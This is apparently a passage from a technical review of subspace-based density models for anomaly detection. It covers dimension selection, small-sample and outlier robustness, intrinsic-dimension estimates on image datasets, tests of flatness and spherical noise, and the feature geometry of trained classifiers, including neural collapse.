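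The rule fails when the noise is weak in each direction but strong in total. Bouveyron and colleagues simulated three groups in 100 dimensions, with subspaces of dimension 2, 5 and 10, in-subspace variances of 150, 100 and 75, and a noise variance of 15 in each remaining direction. The two-dimensional subspace holds only 17% of its group's total variance (300 of 1,770), so a rule that keeps 95% of the variance would give that group 95 dimensions instead of 2.

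The scree test instead selects the dimension after which all differences between neighbouring sorted eigenvalues are smaller than a threshold. For the two-dimensional group, the drop from 150 to 15 is easy to find, regardless of the total noise variance. All groups use the same threshold, but their estimated dimensions can differ.

Bouveyron and colleagues choose the threshold with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), −2 log L + ν log n, where L is the likelihood, ν the number of free parameters and n the number of points. They select the model with the lowest value. If all groups share one dimension, they use BIC to choose that dimension directly.

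BIC penalizes each extra direction. A tenth direction in 100 dimensions adds about 90 parameters, which adds a penalty of about 90 × ln(1,000), or 620, when the dataset has 1,000 points. For a group with 300 of those points, the direction's variance must be nearly five times the noise variance for the gain in likelihood to outweigh this penalty. With a hundred times as much data, 1.3 times is enough. If the eigenvalues fall gradually, without a clear drop, the dimension that BIC selects will therefore grow with the sample size.

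In the simulation of 1,000 points, the scree test and BIC together recovered the three groups and their dimensions of 2, 5 and 10. BIC was lowest for three groups, at 407, and was 414 for both two and four. When Bouveyron and colleagues allowed only two groups, the fit merged two of the real ones into a group with 16 dimensions, close to the sum of 5 and 10. With four groups, it split the two-dimensional group into two, each of dimension 2. So the wrong number of groups can also lead to wrong dimensions, and an implausibly large subspace may be a sign that a group is really two.

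For a detector, choosing too few dimensions is usually worse than choosing too many. If the analyst gives the example class nine dimensions instead of ten, the missing direction's variance of 4 goes into the noise average, which becomes 4.9 / 91, or 0.054, more than five times the true value. A random move of length 1 then adds 17 to the score instead of 90. Ordinary variation along the missing direction also raises the standard deviation of normal scores from 14 to over 100, so the move becomes undetectable. Adding an eleventh dimension would do almost no harm if the class had plenty of data.

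Trapote and colleagues re-estimate the dimensions in every round with a scree test that compares each drop between successive eigenvalues with the largest drop. In simulations with true dimensions of 10 and 5, the method grouped at least 95% of points correctly when it started from a dimension of 1 or 5, but only 60% to 65% when it started from 15, so they recommend starting from a low dimension.

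### Small samples

The last section's test on data that violated the model's assumption partly shows how having fewer points affects the estimates. The largest true eigenvalue of each group was 100 times the smallest. With fewer than about 1,000 points, the estimate of this ratio from a full covariance matrix grew sharply, while the corresponding ratio in the subspace model, a_k1 / b_k, stayed stable down to 150 points. But the model's grouping got worse below 500 points. Stable variances are not enough to prevent this, probably because the leading eigenvectors and the grouping itself also become unreliable.

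When a class has fewer points than dimensions, its sample covariance matrix has at most n_k − 1 eigenvalues above zero. For 13 points in 1,024 dimensions, at least 1,012 eigenvalues are exactly zero. Unlike a full Gaussian, the subspace model still works, because b_k averages the zeros with the remaining positive eigenvalues. Bouveyron and colleagues computed the leading eigenvectors from a 13 by 13 matrix of inner products between the points, which made the computation 500 times faster. But d_k has to stay below 12, because at 12 the subspace passes through every training point, b_k is zero, and any new point off the subspace gets an infinite score.

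Even when b_k is positive, it is too small. The fitted mean and subspace adapt to the noise in the training points, which uses up d_k + 1 of the n_k degrees of freedom. If the signal is much stronger than the noise, the estimate comes out at roughly

b_k (1 − (d_k + 1) / n_k)

With 50 training points, the estimated noise variance for the example class is about 22% too low. The fitted subspace is also slightly tilted, so new points lie further from it than from the true subspace, which raises their squared residuals by at least about 22%. Their noise term therefore averages at least 90 × 1.22 / 0.78, or about 140, instead of 90.

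This bias does not show up in the training data, because their noise term averages exactly 90 by construction. The threshold of 124 is meant to accept 95% of normal inputs but would reject most of them. Choosing the threshold on held-out data restores the overall false-alarm rate, but if the classes differ in size, the small ones will still produce most of the false alarms. With 5,000 training points per class, the bias is only 0.2%.

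### One noise variance for all classes

One remedy for small classes is to pool the noise level b across classes. The estimate is the average leftover variance over all classes, weighted by class size, so classes with thousands of points largely determine the noise level used for a class with 13. Bouveyron and colleagues consider this natural when all the data come from the same acquisition process, such as one camera. Pooling doesn't correct errors in the orientation of a small class's subspace.

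In simulations with 1,000 points in three groups, pooling the noise estimates across groups reduced the share of correctly grouped points by 5 to 14 percentage points when the true noise variances differed. When they were equal, pooling changed the share by at most 4 points in either direction, with no consistent gain. The lack of gain isn't surprising, because a group of 300 points in 100 dimensions already supplies nearly 30,000 numbers for estimating its variance. Pooling should help most with much smaller classes.

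In a detector, separate noise variances can let anomalies pass as members of a noisy class, as the last section showed, but pooling the variances also has a drawback. If two equally common classes have noise variances of 0.01 and 0.04, the pooled value is 0.025. The noise term then averages 36 for members of the less noisy class and 144 for members of the noisier one, whereas with separate variances it would average 90 for both. Nearly all false alarms will come from the noisier class, and an anomaly near the less noisy class must lie much further from that class's subspace before the detector flags it.

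A compromise is to limit how much the noise variances may differ. Trapote and colleagues set a maximum ratio between the largest and the smallest, with a separate limit for the in-subspace variances. A maximum ratio of 1 is the same as pooling. Without a finite limit, their fit has no solution, because a group could shrink onto a few points that lie exactly in a subspace, where b_k tends to zero and the likelihood to infinity.

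### Contaminated training data

A few training points that don't belong to any class can badly distort these estimates, because variances depend on squared distances. Suppose the example class has 500 training points and one of them is an outlier at distance 50 along a noise direction. It adds 50² / 500 = 5 to the variance along that direction, which is more than the variance of 4 along any direction in the subspace, so the outlier's direction becomes the leading eigenvector. A new anomaly at distance 10 along it then adds 100 / 5 = 20 to the score. Without the outlier in the training data, it would add 100 / 0.01 = 10,000.

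Trimming removes such points during the fit. TCLUST, an established clustering method, fits Gaussians with full covariance matrices and sets aside a fixed fraction of the points, those with the lowest density, before each parameter update. Trapote and colleagues added this step to the subspace model and tested it on two Gaussian groups in 200 dimensions with 5% uniformly scattered outliers. The trimmed subspace model grouped the points almost perfectly when it started from a suitable dimension, while TCLUST never exceeded 60% accuracy. The researchers gave both methods the true number of groups and the true fraction of outliers, which an analyst wouldn't normally know.

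Their test on real data used 1,756 images of the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, each 16 by 16 pixels. They added 195 images of other digits and 45 artificial images, mostly patterns such as stripes and spirals. Trimming 20% of the data removed all 240 outliers, and the error rate on the remaining images was about 7%. The estimated dimensions were 13, 14 and 20. Since 20 was the maximum they allowed, that class may need more.

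Without trimming, the error rate was above 39%. Most of the outliers ended up in one group, and the 3s and 5s were combined in another. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because trimming also removed 159 genuine digits, probably including many of the hardest ones. But even counting all of these as errors, the trimmed fit grouped 84% of the genuine digits correctly, compared with just over 60% for the untrimmed fit.

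Removing genuine digits would affect a detector more. Trimming discarded nearly 15% of the genuine 8s but only 6% of the 5s. Losing the most unusual members of a class makes its estimated variances too small, so the fitted model will produce more false alarms on new inputs from that class.

Another approach keeps all the points but gives distant ones less influence. Pesevski, Franczak and McNicholas (2017), in *Subspace Clustering with the Multivariate-t Distribution*, replace each Gaussian with a t distribution, whose density falls more slowly far from the mean. A parameter ν controls how slowly, with smaller values giving heavier tails. (Both this method and the trimmed one go by the name tHDDC.) In each round, a point at squared Mahalanobis distance M² from a group's mean gets the weight

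u = (ν + p) / (ν + M²)

With p = 100 and ν = 3, a typical point with M² = 100 has a weight of 1, and a point with M² = 10,000 has a weight of about 0.01. The weighted mean and covariance matrix then give the estimates of the subspace and b_k as before.

Pesevski and colleagues simulated ten datasets from two t-distributed groups with very heavy tails (ν of 2 and 3). They measured agreement with the true groups by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groupings. The t version scored 0.995. The Gaussian version scored 0.021 because it used extra groups to cover the scattered points. The data came from the t model itself, so the test strongly favoured the t version.

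The gap was much smaller on most of Pesevski and colleagues' real data. For 178 Italian wines of three varieties, the t version scored 0.758 with the four groups selected by BIC, and the Gaussian version scored 0.658 with eight. When they fixed the number of groups at three, both versions scored 0.933. The heavier tails had mainly helped BIC select a better number of groups, and a detector trained on labelled classes already has that number.

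Methods that use only the distance to the subspace also do badly when subspaces cross, much as they did with the hemisphere in Tipping and Bishop's test. Trapote and colleagues show this with robust linear grouping, an older trimmed method of that kind, in which one group can take in distant points that belong to another. In a simulation where both groups had the same set of directions, its average accuracy stayed below 90% and varied widely between runs, even though it had the true dimensions. The trimmed subspace density, which has an in-subspace term, kept close to perfect accuracy when it started from a suitable dimension.

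### Finding outliers without fitting subspaces

One can also remove outliers before fitting anything, and for some such tests there are proofs of when they work. Heckel and Bölcskei (2013), in *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding*, analyse a very simple one. Scale all N points to length 1, and compute the inner product of each pair, which is the cosine of the angle between them. A point is an outlier if its largest inner product with any other point, ignoring the sign, is below

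√(6 log N / p)

The test works because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Two of them have an inner product of about 1/√p, and even the largest of N such products is unlikely to exceed the threshold. Two random points in the same d-dimensional subspace have a typical inner product of 1/√d, which is much larger if d is small compared with p. A point in a well-populated subspace will therefore almost certainly have at least one neighbour above the threshold, provided that

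d / p ≤ 1 / (6 log N)

for the largest subspace dimension d. The theorem then bounds both kinds of error. With N₀ outliers, the test finds all of them with probability at least 1 − 2N₀/N², which is 99.99% for 50 outliers among 1,000 points. The chance of wrongly flagging any member of a subspace falls exponentially with the number of points in it. The bound on this chance is 27% for a subspace with 20 points and below 0.1% for one with 50. The subspaces may cross or lie at any angle to each other.

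The condition on d/p is strict in moderate dimensions. For 1,000 points it requires p to be at least 41 times d, so the 10-dimensional group in the 2006 simulation would need p = 414 instead of 100. For 50,000 images with p = 3,072, it allows subspaces of up to 47 dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the test may also work when it is not met.

When the data are noisy, Heckel and Bölcskei use a threshold 2.3 times as high, and the condition becomes d/p ≤ c / ((1 + σ²)² log N), where σ² is the total noise variance of a point whose noise-free part has length 1, and c is a constant they don't specify. If noise and signal are equally strong (σ² = 1), the largest allowed dimension is a quarter of what it is when noise is very weak.

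The test of Soltanolkotabi and Candès, which writes each point as a weighted sum of the others, has a similar guarantee. As Heckel and Bölcskei state it, this guarantee also allows the number of outliers to grow exponentially with p/d. For datasets with more points than dimensions, part of its condition rearranges to d/p ≤ c log(n/d) / log(N/p), where n is the number of points in the subspace and c is another unspecified constant, so having more points per subspace dimension helps. But the test has to solve N optimisation problems with about N unknowns each, whereas Heckel and Bölcskei's simpler test needs only the inner products.

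Both theorems assume that the subspaces pass through the origin, and their proofs require the points to be spread evenly over all directions in their subspace. Heckel and Bölcskei point out in *Noisy Subspace Clustering via Thresholding* (2013) that a d-dimensional flat set away from the origin always lies in a (d + 1)-dimensional subspace through it, so adding one dimension satisfies the first condition. But points far from the origin aren't spread evenly over the directions in that larger subspace. For example, pixel values in raw images are never negative, so two photographs of unrelated things can have a large inner product, and an outlier would pass the test. Subtracting the overall mean first reduces this problem.

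The assumption about outliers is harder to fix. The theorems require outliers to be independent as well as uniformly random in direction, so that they don't resemble one another either. Two photographs of the same unfamiliar object have an inner product close to 1, so the inner-product test flags neither. In the digit experiment, 195 of the 240 outliers were images of other digits, many of which probably resemble one another.

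## How is the assumption tested on raw data, and does it hold?

A fitting procedure returns a subspace, a dimension and a noise variance for any class, even if the data have no such structure. Testing for that structure requires five separate checks: that the data have few dimensions, that the classes form separate pieces, that the pieces differ in dimension, that each piece is flat, and that the variation outside it is equally strong in every direction. Researchers have tested the first three on standard image datasets. The likelihood depends more on the last two, but there is less evidence about them and it is less favourable.

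### Counting dimensions with neighbour distances

Suppose points are spread evenly over a flat set of dimension d. The number of points within a distance r of any one of them is proportional to r^d, so doubling r doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a plane. Levina and Bickel built an estimator on this fact. Let T_j(x) be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate at x from its k nearest neighbours is

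m_k(x) = [ (1 / (k − 1)) Σ_j log(T_k(x) / T_j(x)) ]⁻¹

with the sum running from 1 to k − 1. Inside the ball of radius T_k, a share (r / T_k)^d of the volume lies within distance r of x. For a neighbour at a random position in the ball, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and minus the logarithm of such a number averages 1. So log(T_k / T_j) averages 1/d, and the formula inverts that average. If the three nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, the two logarithms are 0.69 and 0.29, their mean is 0.49, and the estimate is 2.04, about right for a plane.

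Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this estimator to popular image datasets. They used a correction by MacKay and Ghahramani, which averages 1/m_k(x) over all points and inverts only once, at the end. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers per image, came out at 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on k. They also compared several estimators on smaller datasets, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

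| Estimator | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levina–Bickel, k = 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Levina–Bickel, k = 20 | 13 | 19 | 26 | 23 |
| Two nearest neighbours (TwoNN) | 15 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Levina–Bickel adjusted for curvature and uneven density (GeoMLE) | 25 | 21 | 96 | 93 |
| Distances along a neighbour graph | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ambient dimension | 784 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 3,072 |

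Every estimate is far below the ambient dimension, but the estimates for CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of almost 14. TwoNN, which uses only the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbors, even gives a higher dimension for the digits than for the photographs. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) cites other work that estimates about 14 dimensions for MNIST and about 35 for CIFAR-10.

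Nobody knows the true dimension of a collection of photographs, so Pope and colleagues tested the Levina–Bickel estimator on images whose dimension they could limit. They used BigGAN, a network that generates an image from 128 random numbers. When they fixed all but 10 of these numbers at zero, the images had at most 10 dimensions, and the estimates for pictures of basenji dogs settled near 10. But with 64 free numbers and 10,000 pictures, the estimates were between 20 and 32, and they were practically the same with 128 free numbers.

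The generator may not use all its inputs fully, so these are only upper limits on the true dimension. In another experiment, they added random noise to CIFAR-10 along 256 directions, so the data had at least 256 dimensions, but the estimates rose only to between 20 and 28. Noise along 2,560 directions gave estimates of 136 to 197. So an estimate of 26 for ordinary photographs doesn't rule out hundreds of other directions in which the photographs vary weakly.

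Part of the problem is that the sample size needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with d. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) therefore treats its high estimates as lower bounds, but considers the samples large enough for natural image categories. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux drew 500 points from a 20-dimensional sphere, and the Levina–Bickel estimate averaged 13.5. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) proposes a method meant to avoid such underestimates. The method gives higher values than TwoNN on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

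Noise, by contrast, raises the estimates. In a calibration test with 500 noisy points in 32 dimensions, *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that TwoNN estimated the dimension of a circle as 18.7 instead of 1. If the circle has radius 1, neighbouring points are about 0.013 apart along it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per coordinate moves each point by about 0.28, so the nearest neighbours reflect almost nothing but the noise. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that noise raised the estimates of all eight methods they tested, and that collecting more data didn't help. More data brings the neighbours closer together, which makes the noise more prominent. Strictly speaking, data with noise in every direction fill the whole ambient space, which is why *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator* calls the problem partly ill-defined.

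So the exact numbers are not very reliable. All these results do fit the looser claim that images vary strongly in few directions and weakly in the rest. Subspace density models rely on this claim, because they treat weak variation as noise.

### Separate pieces of different dimension

Brown and colleagues trained generative networks to test whether classes form separate pieces. These networks continuously map random numbers from a connected set to images, so the images they can produce form a connected set too. A single network trained on all the digits will therefore also produce some shapes between a 2 and an 8. If the classes are separate, training one network per class should give better images.

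They used the same architecture and amount of computing in both cases. Ten networks still have more parameters than one, so they also trained ten networks on random tenths of the data. They scored the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

With Wasserstein autoencoders, one type of generator, splitting by class reduced FID from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST, from 51.2 to 36.8 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting at random worsened FID on all three. On SVHN, the random split had a slightly better average than the split by class, but the differences were within the margin of error. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class raised FID from 145.0 to 209.9, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. With a second type of generator, splitting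 by class reduced FID on SVHN from 93.2 to 86.4 but did not reduce it on CIFAR-100.

Brown and colleagues regard separate pieces as the simplest explanation for the gains. The gains could also arise because a single class is less varied than the whole dataset and so easier to generate, even if a few unusual images connect it to other classes. The test can't distinguish an empty gap between classes from a sparse one, and Brown and colleagues accept that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may overlap. Either kind of gap is enough for a detector, because both have low density. The union-of-subspaces model doesn't require a gap, since subspaces may cross. The experiment supports modelling each class separately, but it doesn't show that each class is flat, because a curved class could produce the same result.

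Applying the Levina–Bickel estimator to each class separately tested whether the dimension differs by class. The estimates varied widely between classes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not on SVHN. Repeating the estimates on random subsets of each class checked whether chance could explain the differences. Except on SVHN, the estimates varied much less between subsets of one class than between classes.

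This check covers random error but not bias. A class with noisier images or unevenly spread examples could get a higher or lower estimate even if its dimension were the same. Classes in CIFAR-100 with higher estimates tended to be harder to classify, which gives the estimates some independent support, but the correlation with accuracy was only about −0.24 to −0.27 across the three trained networks.

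Another of their experiments shows why a single estimate of dimension for a whole dataset can mislead. They combined two equal sets of generated pictures of golden retrievers, one made with all 120 of the generator's random inputs free to vary and the other with only one free. The estimates were 22 and 3 for the separate sets but 5 for the combined data. The combined estimate is low because the MacKay–Ghahramani correction averages reciprocals, which gives something close to the harmonic mean of the separate estimates, here 5.3, and the smaller value dominates that mean. A dataset with a few low-dimensional classes can therefore appear to have a lower dimension than most of its classes do.

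Brown and colleagues conclude that a union of manifolds describes image datasets better than a single manifold. They note that they tested only images, and that the dimension may also vary within a class, which their hypothesis doesn't cover. On the real image datasets, their generative models did no better when each class had its own estimated dimension than when all classes shared one value.

### A low dimension does not make a class flat

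Suppose a row of 100 pixels is black except for one white pixel, which can be in any position. One number describes each image, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But the 100 possible images are all perpendicular to one another, because no two have their white pixel in the same place. Their covariance matrix has 99 equal nonzero eigenvalues, which gives PCA no basis for discarding any of those directions, and the smallest flat set containing the images has 99 dimensions. Blurring the dot would reduce that number, because neighbouring images would then overlap. But sharp edges that move across a photograph behave much like the unblurred dot, so images of a class of objects that appear in different positions are unlikely to lie in a low-dimensional flat set in pixel space.

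A test for flatness compares residuals at different scales. The analyst takes a point and its nearest neighbours, fits a d-dimensional flat set to them by PCA, records the typical residual, and repeats this with larger and larger neighbourhoods. If the class is flat, the residual levels off at the size of the noise. If it is curved, the residual grows with the square of the neighbourhood's radius. For example, on a circle of radius 10, a point at distance r along the tangent lies about r²/20 from the tangent line. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it hides the deviation of 0.05 at r = 1 but not the deviation of 0.8 at r = 4.

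The test therefore needs neighbourhoods that are large compared with the noise but small compared with the radius of curvature. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) explains that the eigenvalues of the local covariance matrix show a clear gap after the first d only in this range. In a sparse dataset, even the nearest neighbours may be too far away, and then a curved sheet looks the same as a thick flat one. Measuring the curvature directly doesn't solve this, because a full description takes d(p − d) curvatures at each point, according to Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux. For a 10-dimensional class of MNIST digits, that is 7,740.

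They also ran simulations on a three-dimensional surface that winds through six dimensions. From 500 points, the Levina–Bickel estimate was 3.4. Local PCA, which counts the large eigenvalues in each neighbourhood, gave 5.8, because the neighbourhoods were big enough for the surface to bend into nearly all six dimensions. Both estimates are useful, but a class subspace needs at least as many dimensions as the local PCA estimate.

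Their real data show a similar gap. One dataset contains 698 images of a sculpted face under changing light and camera position, with three degrees of freedom in total. Most methods based on neighbour distances gave dimension estimates between 3.5 and 5.9, and local PCA gave 10. For 6,742 images of the digit 1, the same group of methods gave 7.9 to 13.0, local PCA gave 15.4, and a version of PCA that adjusts for curvature gave 84.7. Curvature is one possible reason for the gap, but Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suspect that the many small eigenvalues in a high-dimensional space add up and distort the estimates from both PCA methods.

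For a detector with one subspace per class, the test has to cover a neighbourhood as large as the whole class. If the residual stayed at the noise level up to that size, that would be strong evidence for a single subspace. A growing residual is harder to interpret because both a curved class and a class made of two flat pieces would produce one.

### When physics makes a class flat

In two of the cases that first motivated the model, the flat structure follows from the way the data arise. One is a matte object in a fixed pose, photographed by a fixed camera under changing light. A matte surface looks equally bright from every viewpoint, and its brightness depends on how directly it faces the lamp. If every visible part faces a distant lamp, the brightness of pixel i is

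x_i = ρ_i n_i · s

where ρ_i is the share of light that the surface reflects, n_i is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the surface, and s points towards the lamp, with a length equal to the lamp's strength. Changing the light changes only the three coordinates of s. Every image is a weighted sum of the same three images, so the class lies exactly in a three-dimensional subspace, however many pixels there are.

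Parts that face away from the lamp break this rule, because their brightness is zero rather than negative. Basri and Jacobs (2003), in *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces*, showed that the images still lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace if the object is convex. They treated brightness as a function of the direction the surface faces and wrote that function as a sum of spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of sine waves on a line. For a single distant lamp, the constant term holds 37.5% of the function's total squared size, the next three terms hold 50%, and the five after that hold 11.7%, for a total of 99.2%. An image lit by several lamps is the sum of the images lit by each one, so the result extends to any combination of distant lights.

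If the object isn't convex, one part can cast a shadow on another, and the edge of the shadow moves across the image much like the white dot. Highlights on a shiny surface move too. Noses cast shadows and skin is slightly shiny, so nine dimensions only approximate the images of a real face. Even where the subspace is accurate, a Gaussian is the wrong density inside it, because lamps can only add light. The images therefore fill a cone with its tip at the all-black image, not an ellipsoid around a mean.

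The other case is a set of points tracked on a rigid object through a video of F frames. A track consists of two image coordinates per frame, so p = 2F. With an affine camera, each coordinate is a weighted sum of the point's three spatial coordinates plus a constant, and the weights and constants depend only on the frame. All tracks from one object therefore lie in a flat set of at most three dimensions, out of 60 for a 30-frame video.

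An affine camera is a good approximation when the object's depth is small compared with its distance from the camera. When the object is closer, its nearer parts look larger, and the tracks no longer lie exactly in one flat set. The object must also be rigid, and the points must stay visible. If the object is flat, such as a poster, the tracks lie in a flat set with only two dimensions. Two objects that move together share one flat set, so no method that uses only the subspaces can separate them.

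When an object slides across the picture, its tracks are flat, but its pixel values trace a curve, as the white dot's do. Flatness therefore depends partly on how the data is represented, and the two physical cases are weak evidence about a class like "dog" in raw pixels, where pose, shape and background all change at once.

### One flat piece per class, or many?

A curved class may still be flat in small regions, and a mixture with many components should then describe it well. *On GANs and GMMs* (Richardson and Weiss, 2018) fitted mixtures of factor analysers to whole images, including those in CelebA, a large collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. It compared the mixtures with generative adversarial networks, the type of network that BigGAN belongs to. The mixtures generated realistic images that were less sharp than the networks' images, but they captured the full variety of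 the training data, which the networks failed to do.

That is good evidence that low-dimensional flat pieces can describe where images lie. But CelebA contains only faces, which a detector might treat as one class, and the model used many pieces to cover it. The result therefore supports a union of many subspaces more than it supports one subspace per class.

Gepperth (2023), in *Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, made such models easier to train on large datasets. Earlier methods usually grouped the data first to get a good starting point, whereas his starts from random centres and updates the model on 100 images at a time. He trained it on three classes of MNIST and three of Fashion-MNIST, with 25 components of four dimensions each. Training succeeded in all ten runs, and the directions within each component captured major variations in the images. He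 set the number of components in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether three larger components would have done as well.

To test whether one subspace per class is enough, one could fit two models with the same number of parameters, one with a single large subspace per class and the other with several small ones, and compare their average log density on images not used in training. If the model with several subspaces did clearly better, the classes would be curved or made of several clusters.

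Fitting a curved set more closely can require many more flat pieces. The distance between the set and a flat piece grows with the square of the piece's width, so halving that distance requires pieces narrower by a factor of √2. For a set that curves in all d of its dimensions, this multiplies the number of pieces by 2^(d/2), which is 32 for d = 10. Each piece would then have far fewer training points for estimating its directions and noise. A mixture with enough components can approximate almost any shape, so a good fit is informative only if the number of components is modest.

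### Is the remaining variation spherical?

Under spherical noise, the true eigenvalues after the first d_k are all equal. An obvious test is to sort the sample eigenvalues and see whether they level off or keep falling. However, sample eigenvalues fall even when the noise is perfectly spherical. According to a classical result by Marchenko and Pastur, with n points and q noise directions they spread over roughly the range from

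b(1 − √(q/n))² to b(1 + √(q/n))²

A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. With a 12-dimensional subspace, q is 3,060, so the eigenvalues would run from about 0.05b to 3.2b, and the largest would be 67 times the smallest by chance alone.

A better test is to find the eigenvectors on one half of the class's data and measure the variance of the other half along each of them. If the noise is spherical and the subspace is accurate, the variances along all the discarded directions should be about equal, because the order of those directions came from chance. If the variances still follow the same order, the noise isn't spherical. Equal variances would not prove that the noise is Gaussian, since independent noise with much heavier tails would pass too.

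Photographs would almost certainly fail this test. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so images vary much more in their coarse patterns than in their fine detail. By a long-established rule of thumb, the variance of a pattern falls with the square of its spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles across the picture. A pattern with 16 cycles then has 1/64 of the variance of one with two. Because this decline is gradual, there is no obvious boundary between the subspace and the noise, and the estimate of b_k depends heavily on where the analyst draws it.

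Handwritten digits break the assumption in a simpler way. Some pixels, such as those in the corners, hardly vary because they are black in nearly every image. Gepperth had to set a minimum for each pixel's noise variance to keep its inverse from growing without bound. With a single b_k for all directions, a faint mark in a blank corner adds little to the score, even if no training digit had one.

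## Do the features of trained networks lie near one subspace per class?

A network can remove much of the curvature that moving objects cause in pixel space. For example, if it averages over the row of 100 pixels with one white dot, its output is the same wherever the dot is, so the whole class becomes a single point in feature space. Real networks combine such averaging with filters learned from labelled examples, and training tends to produce combinations that make the classes easier to separate.

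The last step of an ordinary classifier computes a score w_k · h + c_k for each class k from the feature vector h and picks the class with the highest score, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. Training therefore also pushes the earlier layers to straighten the classes out, but only enough to put them on opposite sides of such boundaries. A class can be shaped like a ball, a needle or a curled sheet and still fit on one side of a flat boundary.

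A more specific argument starts from the softmax function, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the features of every class were Gaussian with a tied covariance, meaning one shared by all classes, the true posterior probabilities would have exactly this form. Earlier researchers used this match to justify fitting such Gaussians to the last layer's features, as Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) recount in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*. But the softmax form does not imply that the features are Gaussian, because many other distributions lead to the same form, as Wan, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*. Even if it did, it would support the tied-covariance model, whereas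 the union-of-subspaces model needs the directions of variation to differ by class.

### What the rank of the features shows

Ndiour and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and collected the training features at three layers. For each layer, they computed the rank of the feature matrix, which is the number of independent directions the features occupy. They also counted the principal components needed to retain 99.5% of the variance.

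| Layer | Units | Rank | Directions holding 99.5% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 512 | 85 | 29 |
| Further in | 256 | 255 | 239 |
| Furthest in | 512 | 478 | 463 |

They describe the inner layers as severely rank-deficient, but the numbers show a severe deficiency only in the layer nearest the output. The other two layers use nearly all their dimensions.

Near the output, the low rank is good evidence for the first claim, that the data are low-dimensional. It is little evidence for or against the second, that each class lies near its own subspace, because the matrix pools all ten classes. Ten class means span at most nine dimensions around their common centre. If the 29 leading directions include those nine, 20 are left for variation within classes. Those 20 could come from ten separate two-dimensional subspaces or from a single 20-dimensional subspace shared by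 every class.

The high ranks further in don't refute the second claim either. Ten 25-dimensional subspaces pointing in different directions would nearly fill a layer of 256 units, although each class would occupy only about a tenth of its dimensions. Deciding between these possibilities requires computing the eigenvalues of each class separately and comparing the subspaces' directions.

The ranks do conflict with spherical noise. In the layer nearest the output, 29 directions hold almost all the variance, another 56 hold the last 0.5%, and the remaining 427 have none, possibly because some units output zero for every training image. A model with a single noise variance would average the variance of the 56 directions with that of the 427 empty ones. If the 56 have equal variances, the average is about an eighth of their true value, and the scores of normal inputs vary about three times as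 much as they would under spherical noise. The model would also treat movement in the 427 empty directions as ordinary noise, as with the blank corners of the digit images. In *FRE*, Ndiour, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) cite the same ranks to motivate a detector that scores an input by its residual alone.

In another experiment from the 2020 paper, Ndiour and colleagues trained a small network on the first four MNIST digits, with only three units in its next-to-last layer so that they could plot the features. One class spread mainly along one axis and the others didn't, so a tied covariance could not describe them. However, three units is unusually few, and the classes might be arranged differently in a wider layer.

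The other result is an indirect test of flatness. Ndiour and colleagues fitted class densities after ordinary PCA and after kernel PCA, which can follow curved structure. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, switching to kernel PCA raised the AUROC from 94.5% to 98.9% in the layer furthest from the output and from 88.8% to 92.7% in the next, but lowered it from 95.0% to 94.6% in the layer nearest the output. This would make sense if the network had flattened the classes by its last layer. But the evidence is weak, because kernel PCA did slightly worse than ordinary PCA in both inner layers when the anomalies were LSUN scene photographs.

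### Ordinary training pulls each class towards a point

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network classifies practically every training image correctly. The loss is still above zero at that stage, because the network can always make its correct answers more confident. They found that the last layer's features then approach a simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four parts:

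- The features of each class shrink towards their class mean, so the average within-class covariance matrix tends to zero.
- The class means, measured from the mean of all features, become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle.
- The classifier's weight vectors become proportional to these means.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

The shared angle is the largest that C vectors can all form with one another, and its cosine is −1/(C − 1). For three classes, the vectors point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, 120° apart. The angle is about 96° for ten classes and barely more than 90° for a thousand.

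The evidence comes from seven image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and three families of network. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks with different learning rates and kept the one with the lowest test error for each combination of dataset and family. All the classes were the same size, and they measured the collapse on the training images.

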